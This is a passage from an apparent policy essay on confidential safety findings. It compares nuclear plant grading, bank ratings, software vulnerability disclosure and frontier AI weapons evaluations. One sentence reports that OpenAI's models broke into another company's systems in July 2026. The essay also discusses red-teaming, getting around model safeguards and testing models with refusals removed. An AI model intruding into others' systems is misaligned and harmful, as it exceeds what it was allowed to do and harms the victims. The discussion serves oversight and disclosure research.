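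The chief executives do learn one another's grades. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes an annual meeting at which the institute's president showed the assembled chief executives the latest grade of every utility, by name. Executives with poor grades faced the people whose opinion they probably valued most. Those people had good reason to be annoyed because, as the book's title suggests, an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO says its members support it because of this shared risk. Addressing the chief executive makes sense if safety depends on the people at the top, and *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, concluded that it does in the oil industry.

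The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), uses INPO's inspection reports to decide whom to insure and at what premium, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A utility with a bad report can't easily find another insurer, because NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best (cited in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024). INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to act, which would make insurance harder to get, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

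Besides their peers and the insurer, plants answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can shut a reactor or revoke its licence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports an argument that the industry keeps up its self-regulation because it fears stricter rules. The law also limits confidentiality. If INPO finds a defect that a plant is legally required to report but has not, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

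INPO credits its programme and the industry's own commitment with large improvements. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. The figures can't show how much of the change came from confidential grades, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there is no group of ungraded American plants to compare with.

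### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO's criticism for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted this history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's team found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive of its concerns about supervision, standards and the plant's culture. INPO returned a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant the lowest grade, 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again about management's defensive attitude, and met the two top executives privately in April 1986. The NRC was also complaining, and its chairman met the chief executive in private that November. The company drew up improvement plans and reorganised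 its management, and INPO raised the grade to 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had reportedly been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned of this from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, without success. Pate's chronology gives no sign that INPO's inspectors had caught the operators sleeping. In the company's own interviews, staff later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

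Even then, senior managers told the NRC that the problems lay mainly with the plant, not with management. INPO disagreed and gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade again in September 1987. Its inspectors presented further findings in October, and the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

Pate widened the readership by asking the company to give copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, and by supplying copies for every board member. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced consequences. Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, after the letter became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

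For more than two years, INPO's private criticism, including its lowest grade, failed to change how the company ran the plant. The reactors stopped only after a whistleblower and a regulator stepped in. INPO's records became useful once other people could read them, because the records showed that top managers had known of serious problems since 1984 and could not blame only the operators.

### What the NRC publishes about security

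The NRC publishes safety inspection reports under each plant's name, so the public does not depend entirely on INPO. It discloses less about security, because a detailed account of how to get past the guards would help an attacker. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it removed much of its security information from public view. It now withholds security inspection reports but posts their cover letters, which name the plant and indicate whether inspectors found violations and roughly how serious they were.

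At least once every three years, the NRC also tests each plant with a mock attack. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core. The NRC reports to Congress each year on its security inspections, in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version gives national totals, including how often the attackers succeeded, but does not name the plants where they did.

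A resident can therefore find out that a local plant had a serious security violation, but not what it was or whether the plant's guards lost a mock attack. Keeping secret the name of a plant whose guards lost is reasonable while the weakness exists, but harder to defend later, since the NRC expects a plant to fix a serious weakness, or cover it with temporary measures, before the inspectors leave.

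Private channels can also fail in security, as they did at Peach Bottom in 2007. That March, a former security manager wrote to the NRC about guards sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to Exelon, which by then owned the plant, and Exelon reported that it could not substantiate it. In September the New York television station WCBS broadcast videos of the sleeping guards. Exelon fired the security contractor, Wackenhut, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman from the watchdog group POGO (2007). The videos could in principle have helped an attacker, but only while the guards kept sleeping on duty, and the guards had stayed in place for months after the private complaint.

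### Secret bank ratings and Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grades are called CAMELS, after the initials of these categories. Examiners explain the grades to the bank's directors and managers and issue written findings that the bank must resolve. The bank may not publish the grades or the findings without permission.

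Supervisors keep the grades secret mainly because they fear bank runs. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If depositors learn that a supervisor doubts their bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, so a published warning could destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Ordinary people protecting their savings can cause this harm, so the information is hazardous even without an attacker. Deposit insurance reduces the danger, but it covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Supervisors also argue that bankers speak more openly to examiners when the conversation stays private.

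Although the grades are secret, banks with worse ones pay higher premiums for deposit insurance, and supervisors can block mergers, stop dividends, remove managers or have the bank closed. In principle, this system is stronger than INPO's because the people who write the findings can also enforce them.

Supervisors had those powers over Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, but used them slowly. Late in 2021 Federal Reserve examiners issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. In May 2022 they added three about its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they downgraded its management and rated its governance deficient, which restricted its ability to expand. In November they issued a finding about its exposure to rising interest rates, which, like their earlier actions, was not made public.

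On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit. Customers withdrew some $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks. The public began to learn of them only in the following weeks. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, along with many of the confidential documents. The review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

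Secrecy had not prevented a run, but publishing the examiners' findings earlier might have caused one sooner. The bank's accounts already showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold, nearly as much as its equity, so a careful investor could see the danger without the findings. Publication would have added that examiners had repeatedly warned managers. Shareholders might have used that in 2022 to demand more capital or new managers, while the bank still had time. Depositors might equally have responded by withdrawing their money, and because so many deposits were uninsured, full publication would have been risky.

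Publishing after the failure carried much less risk, because the bank no longer had depositors to frighten away. The documents let outsiders judge the supervisors as well as the bank. Federal law requires a similar review by an inspector general when a failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. Publication came too late to help Silicon Valley Bank, but it gave supervisors elsewhere a reason to act faster, since their own private decisions might later become public.

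### Which of these pressures exist in frontier AI

The private hospital reports in Wisconsin went only to managers. Confidential grades for nuclear plants and banks reach people who can impose consequences for a poor grade: peers who will suffer from an accident, an insurer that sets premiums, and a regulator that can restrict or close the business. Frontier AI partly has such peers, but it has very little such insurance and has such regulators only in some places.

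AI developers depend on one another to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. Consistent with this, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, as Charnock and colleagues report. But developers also compete for customers and staff, whereas most electric utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a developer would take a bigger commercial risk by showing rivals a poor grade. The AI industry also has no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting, with its universal membership and single grading scale. The four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and colleagues propose would not supply such a scale, because the levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, rather than how safe the company is.

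Insurance is further behind. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for them. An insurer that had to pay for an AI accident would have a reason to ask for the confidential audit and charge more after a bad one. Setting the price would be harder than it is for NEIL, which can draw on decades of similar inspections at similar plants. An insurer of frontier models would have few past losses to study and a product that changes every few months. Using government purchasing may be easier. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence, so a developer that failed one could lose revenue without the public reading the details.

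The power to stop a company was decisive at Peach Bottom, and comparisons between AI and other industries can mislead on this point. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing, and Anthropic has likened its resident evaluators to bank examiners. But bank examiners enter under a federal statute and work for an agency that can restrict the bank, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company agreed to it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model's availability on the market, but no US agency issues frontier developers an operating licence that it could withdraw.

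For now, an evaluator's strongest recourse for a confidential finding is usually inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior safety employee accountable for responding, and sending serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As these assessments mature, they would bring in a government agency for particularly serious problems that other mechanisms have failed to fix. Pate also took his complaint past the chief executive to the board, but by then the NRC had shut the reactors and would decide when they could restart.

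## Software flaws: naming the vendor before describing the flaw

An evaluator who works inside an AI developer can take an ignored finding to the company's board, but the developer may still be able to keep it from the public. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can instead apply pressure by reporting it privately to the vendor and announcing a date on which they will publish it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, also publishes the vendor's name within about a week of reporting the flaw, while keeping the flaw itself secret.

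### From open-ended secrecy to fixed deadlines

Researchers argued for years about what to do with a newly found vulnerability, a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit. Some published everything at once, which let users protect themselves and forced the vendor to hurry, but also gave attackers the details before a fix existed. Others told only the vendor and let it choose when to go public. Attackers then couldn't read about the flaw, but they could still find it themselves, and the vendor could keep the finding secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

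Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the affected company about a flaw privately first and publishing after an agreed or fixed delay. In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded internet security project, set its delay at 45 days. It would then publish whether or not the vendor had a patch, though it might move the date for unusual cases, such as a flaw that attackers were already using (CERT/CC, 2000). This meant a vendor could no longer keep a flaw secret by ignoring it. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the example code that shows how to use a flaw, so attackers still had to write their own.

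Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. If a vendor says it won't fix the flaw, the team publishes the details without waiting for the deadline.

By July 2025, Project Zero had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. It describes the other 95.5% as fixed under deadline, including fixes made during a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began in 2015, vendors fixed about 85% within 90 days and another 12% during the grace period. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors had other reasons to speed up, but the contrast with the earlier decade is large.

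One objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Google Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a different flaw, and that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. It also makes exceptions when a delay would prevent widespread harm, and has made five in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, which stayed secret for 216 days.

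AI has weakened the part of this reply that depends on attacks taking a lot of work to build. Silvanovich (2026), a member of Project Zero, writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made it faster to find and exploit flaws, and that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich treats this as a reason for shorter secrecy, though it could also be used to argue for longer secrecy. If attackers are likely to find the same flaw on their own, secrecy protects users for less time and vendors need to fix flaws sooner.

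In November 2026 Project Zero therefore dropped the grace period and announced shorter deadlines of 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. It phased them in because vendors had warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. Vendors also feared that they would neglect more serious flaws that had no deadline, or that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline.

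### Project Zero's early notices

On July 29, 2025, Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of privately reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details.

The trial's main purpose was to help other companies that depend on the vendor. When a chip company fixes its driver, phone makers must add the fix to their own software before it reaches users. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the public entry knows to ask the chip company about the flaw. The entry also makes suppression easier to detect, because anyone can note the deadline and check whether the details appear.

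In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the pressure on vendors but feared that entries with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products.

Willis had already answered the first worry by arguing that all complex software has flaws, so the news that one exists shouldn't alarm users or tell attackers much. On the second, Google does at least list its own missed deadlines. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page showed six unfixed flaws past their deadline, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. But 33 of the 44 flaws still within their deadline were Apple's, and Google chooses whose products to examine.

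The volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a free video-processing program that many commercial services rely on, had a different complaint. Big Sleep, a Google AI agent covered by the trial, found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a format used in a 1995 video game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers called the report "CVE slop", after the standard catalogue of software flaws, and asked whether trillion-dollar companies should send volunteers AI-found bugs without fixes. Niedermayer (2025), an FFmpeg developer, wrote that the continuous stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late. Those issues came from other tools as well as Big Sleep, so early naming was at most a small part of the problem. Still, a deadline works best on a company that has the resources to fix a flaw and has been putting it off. Project Zero says it often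 suggests patches, which help volunteers more than a deadline does.

So far the trackers give little sign that early naming has sped up fixes.

| Flaws reported | Number | Not fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 15% |
| June to December 2025 | 39 | 36% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 20% |

(The last two rows are counts from Project Zero's public trackers, and the first overlaps slightly with the second.)

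The recent samples are small, and Google's Project Zero had been looking more at chips and drivers, which may take longer to fix. The figures also don't measure the delay the trial was meant to shorten, which is the time between a vendor's fix and its arrival on users' devices. The 2026 tracker has a column for the first device known to be protected, but it is marked "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 resolved flaws. One 2025 entry on Project Zero's earlier tracker shows that a Samsung fix reached a Galaxy S24 Ultra three weeks after Samsung completed it. Project Zero has decided to keep publishing early notices, but Silvanovich's announcement includes no evidence of their effect.

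### Proving that a finding existed without revealing it

Outsiders learn from an early notice that a report exists, but they can't tell whether the text published later is the one the vendor received. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. With a good hash function, the only known practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash is to guess texts and hash each one.

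Guessing is a real danger when the text is short. Suppose an auditor finds that "Product B accepts an empty password" and publishes only the hash of that sentence. If there are 20 likely products and 50 common flaws, an attacker can write out all 1,000 combinations, hash them in well under a second and see which one matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a random value:

1. The auditor generates a random number *r* of 128 bits and puts it in front of the finding *m*.
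2. The auditor publishes the hash of the combined text, *c* = H(*r*, *m*), and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
3. After the deadline, the auditor publishes *r* and *m*.
4. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result is *c*.

An attacker now has to guess *r* as well. There are 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the 1,000 candidates become about 3.4 × 10⁴¹, far too many to try. The auditor also can't swap in a different finding later, because finding a second text with the same hash is impractical.

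A match proves that the text existed when the hash became public and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the finding is true or serious, since a false claim can be hashed too. An auditor could also publish one hash for "Product B is safe" and another for "Product B is unsafe", then reveal whichever text turned out convenient. To rule this out, the auditor has to list every hash publicly and account for any whose text it hasn't revealed.

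### Anthropic's ledger of unpatched flaws

Anthropic used commitments of this kind in 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of documents about flaws and exploits in web browsers, operating systems and other software, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They also warned that a hashed file "could be empty", because a hash does not prove anything about a file's contents.

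In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger. On May 22, the ledger listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, Anthropic had listed 7,349 hashes, reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

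Each hash covers a document containing the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a severity rating, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic reveals this information in stages, in almost the reverse of Project Zero's order.

| Stage | Project Zero publishes | Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the private report | Nothing | The hash and a commitment date |
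| Soon after the report | Vendor, product, report date and deadline | Severity ratings, status and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window | Technical details | Project, type of flaw and the text behind the hash |

Unlike Project Zero's notices, which put pressure on the vendor, Anthropic's ledger puts almost none on a slow maintainer, because nobody can see who the maintainer is. The ledger does let outsiders check on Anthropic. About three weeks after it opened, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day limit and still unrevealed, with 168 more due within a month. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he also complained that the policy's extensions and exceptions made the real deadline hard to determine.

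Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past the deadline and still secret. Anthropic gave their maintainers 30 more days, with publication to start on January 1, 2027. From that date, its deadline for new reports falls to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws and publishing the others would have helped attackers. But the ledger could only show that Anthropic was late, so publication still depended on the goodwill of a finder that could extend its own deadline.

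The scheme has technical weaknesses too. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash, so an outsider needs a saved copy of the ledger to prove the timing. Anthropic's list of what goes into each document also doesn't include a random value, which would prevent someone from guessing the text and checking the guess against the hash. That probably doesn't matter for long technical reports, which nobody could guess word for word, but it would matter for a one-sentence finding.

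The hashes also don't show how good the findings are. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review. It warns that those reports may include false alarms. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates. It kept the duplicates' hashes on the ledger and marked them, so outsiders could see the correction.

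### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers who find a software flaw know where to report it, roughly what to include and how long the vendor has to respond. Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model often know none of this. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for the researchers who find them, and a system for notifying every affected developer.

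A standard report on a model's flaw would need more detail than a software bug report, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, while a software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps on the same version. To confirm the flaw, a developer needs to know which version of the model the researcher used, how many attempts they made, and how many of those produced the flaw.

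Researchers need legal protection because testing a model's safeguards often means breaking its terms of use, as the Gender Shades auditors also risked doing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices, and not to close the researchers' accounts, which would end their work just as effectively. It also objects to letting the company alone decide what counts as good faith, which was the policy at Meta and Anthropic at the time. A company with that power could withdraw protection from researchers whose findings it disliked. However, a developer's promise cannot bind a public prosecutor or another company.

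Notifying every affected developer is harder. Anthropic has argued for a process, modelled on software disclosure, through which developers would tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them (*Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*). For now, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. But researchers may not know which other models share the flaw, and may not have permission to test them.

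Wider notice also carries risks. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Anthropic accepts those risks for software flaws that affect many projects at once. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to warn every affected maintainer before the finding becomes public.

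### When there is no patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on the flaw becoming less dangerous with time. Once a vendor has released a patch and users have installed it, the details are of little use to attackers but still useful to other programmers. Some flaws take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share. For these, Anthropic agrees on a separate timeline with the vendor, but this approach still depends on an eventual fix.

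A model that has learned something dangerous may never get an equivalent fix. Its developer can train it to refuse certain questions or add a filter that blocks the answers, but the knowledge may remain, and someone may get around the safeguard. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep improving the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer has released the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone with a copy can keep using the old version. Publishing a working method after 90 days could then do as much harm as publishing it on the first day.

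The deadline can still be useful if the evaluator promises to publish the developer's name, the date of the report and a judgement of the developer's response, but not the method, which is riskier to disclose. CERT/CC similarly published flaws and held back exploit code, and evaluators who test for weapons-related knowledge already withhold such details. The developer could not suppress the whole matter by waiting, although readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement of a weakness they couldn't examine.

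A cryptographic commitment would reduce that need for trust a little. The evaluator could publish a hash of the text combined with a random value, and never release the text to the public. A court, or a government office that receives incident reports, could later obtain the text and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

Naming the vendor early can work for AI only if the notice is vague. A notice such as "An evaluator reported a safeguard weakness to this developer on March 3" gives an attacker about as little information as one of Project Zero's entries, because every large model probably has some weakness. A notice that also named the dangerous subject would be hazardous.

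If the same weakness affects several companies' models, even a vague notice would put pressure only on the developer it names. The others may not know they have a problem. If the evaluator warns them all first, more people learn the secret and a leak becomes more likely. The evaluator must then choose between waiting for the slowest developer and publishing while some models are still exposed.

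## Tests for biological and chemical weapons help: publishing the verdict without the details

Long before AI evaluators, biologists had to deal with a finding that no patch could make harmless. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. An explanation of how it could spread more easily might help scientists spot a coming pandemic, but someone might also use it to start one.

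### The bird-flu papers

The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this. The journals were willing to consider the cuts, but the editor of *Science* first wanted the government to work out how responsible scientists would get the omitted details.

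Many people had a good reason to ask for the withheld details. Laboratories that sample birds wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and vaccine developers wanted to test their products. Sharing the details only with such people would have required deciding who qualified, in dozens of countries, and then stopping all of them from leaking the text. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this even harder. Nobody found a workable arrangement, and in February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay.

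In March the board read revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June. The board voted this way partly because no one had found a sharing scheme, but also because Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets did not die after catching the virus through the air, and because members had heard more about how the data could help surveillance.

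AI evaluators can withhold more than the virologists could, provided that someone independent can read the withheld material. This is because far fewer people need it. The developer needs the transcript of a dangerous conversation to fix the model, and an outside expert needs it to check the verdict, but hundreds of laboratories do not.

### How evaluators test for weapons help

The cheapest test is a fixed set of questions, often about things that go wrong in a laboratory, with answers that experts have agreed on. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Such a test is easy to repeat on every new model. But a high score doesn't show that a user would succeed in the laboratory, because answering questions is very different from working with living material.

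In red teaming, experts try to develop an attack with the model's help and then judge how much the model contributed. Anthropic asks them to rate the model from 0 to 4. A 0 means it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 3 means using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offered insights that few experts in the world could. The experts also rate, from 0 to 3, whether the resulting plan could work.

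An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift. These trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but they are slow and need many participants to detect a modest effect.

For much of this testing, Anthropic uses a version of the model that hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would lower the scores and hide how much help a user could get by bypassing the safeguards.

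Developers publish the results in a system card, usually as a *threshold verdict*, a statement of whether the model has crossed a defined level of dangerous capability, without the supporting details. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of that kind.

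### Anthropic's verdicts, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic later explained that improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic published much of the evidence in its *System card* (2025), which covered uplift trials, red teaming and several knowledge tests. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The groups were small, but readers could see the size of the effect behind the decision.

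Anthropic published less about the safeguards themselves. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. According to Anthropic, the internal version has more detail on three kinds of material: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. This list is useful, but readers can't tell from it which reason explains a particular gap.

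By 2026 Anthropic already treated its strongest models as past the lower threshold, so it had little left to decide about that one. The higher threshold, CB-2, was harder to judge. In June Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

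On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model past CB-1 but short of CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of its weaknesses. Much of the support for this verdict therefore comes from the evidence on Mythos 5.1.

The expert evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Anthropic reported that the biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors and invented figures. People who knew the subject caught these mistakes, but others carried them forward.

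A separate exercise was more concerning. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If a model lets generalists nearly match specialists at planning a defence, it may also help them do so at planning an attack. Five teams are too few to settle the question.

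In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another timed exercise, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the two exercises were comparable, the work the model saved had grown by nearly 80% in seven weeks. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's poor judgement, such as its tendency to overestimate how new an idea was.

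| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Lower threshold not ruled out | Past the lower threshold, short of the higher | Short of the higher threshold |
| Published | Types of test, scores and a redacted safeguards report | Verdict, reasons and safeguards applied | Verdict, exercise results and the model's weaknesses |
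| Withheld | Hazardous test content and parts of the safeguards report | Hazardous test content and the experts' attack scenarios | Hazardous test content and the experts' attack scenarios |
| Outsiders who saw more | US and UK government institutes that tested the model | Frontier Design, an outside evaluator, and METR, on AI research only | Exercise teams and graders, and METR, on AI research only |

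Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR as external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, and explained that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. It covered the same subject for Mythos 5.2. A reader who sees METR's name in the announcement might wrongly assume that it checked the biology verdict.

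### Who decides where the line is

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major system card, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have led to the opposite verdict. He also doubted that gradually rising scores would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic publishes numerical markers for some tests. On two long virology tasks it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But these tests concern CB-1, which Anthropic already assumes its strongest models have passed. The CB-2 verdict depends more on expert opinion, and an outsider can't say in advance what combination of opinions would change it.

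The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article also reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic would have found it much harder to clear the same models under the old wording.

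There is a reasonable case for the change. Almost any good research assistant gives a skilled chemist significant help, so the old wording might soon have covered every capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section disclosing the revision. Anthropic kept safeguards on models it judged not to have crossed the threshold. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Anthropic's more capable models. For Mythos 5.2, the company offers the public a version called Fable with strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research must apply for Mythos itself, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even so, the company that wants to sell the model writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result.

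A verdict can depend on what the developer does by default when the evidence is unclear, and a bare "crossed" or "not crossed" doesn't show that choice. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but concluded that o3 had not reached its "High" threshold. A month later, Anthropic was similarly uncertain about Opus 4 and decided to act as if the model had crossed the company's threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

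*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It finds that all three were weak on sample questions and testing conditions, but that each gave useful details the others left out. Since each company published something its rivals didn't, danger to the public can't explain all of the gaps.

### A trial with published effect sizes

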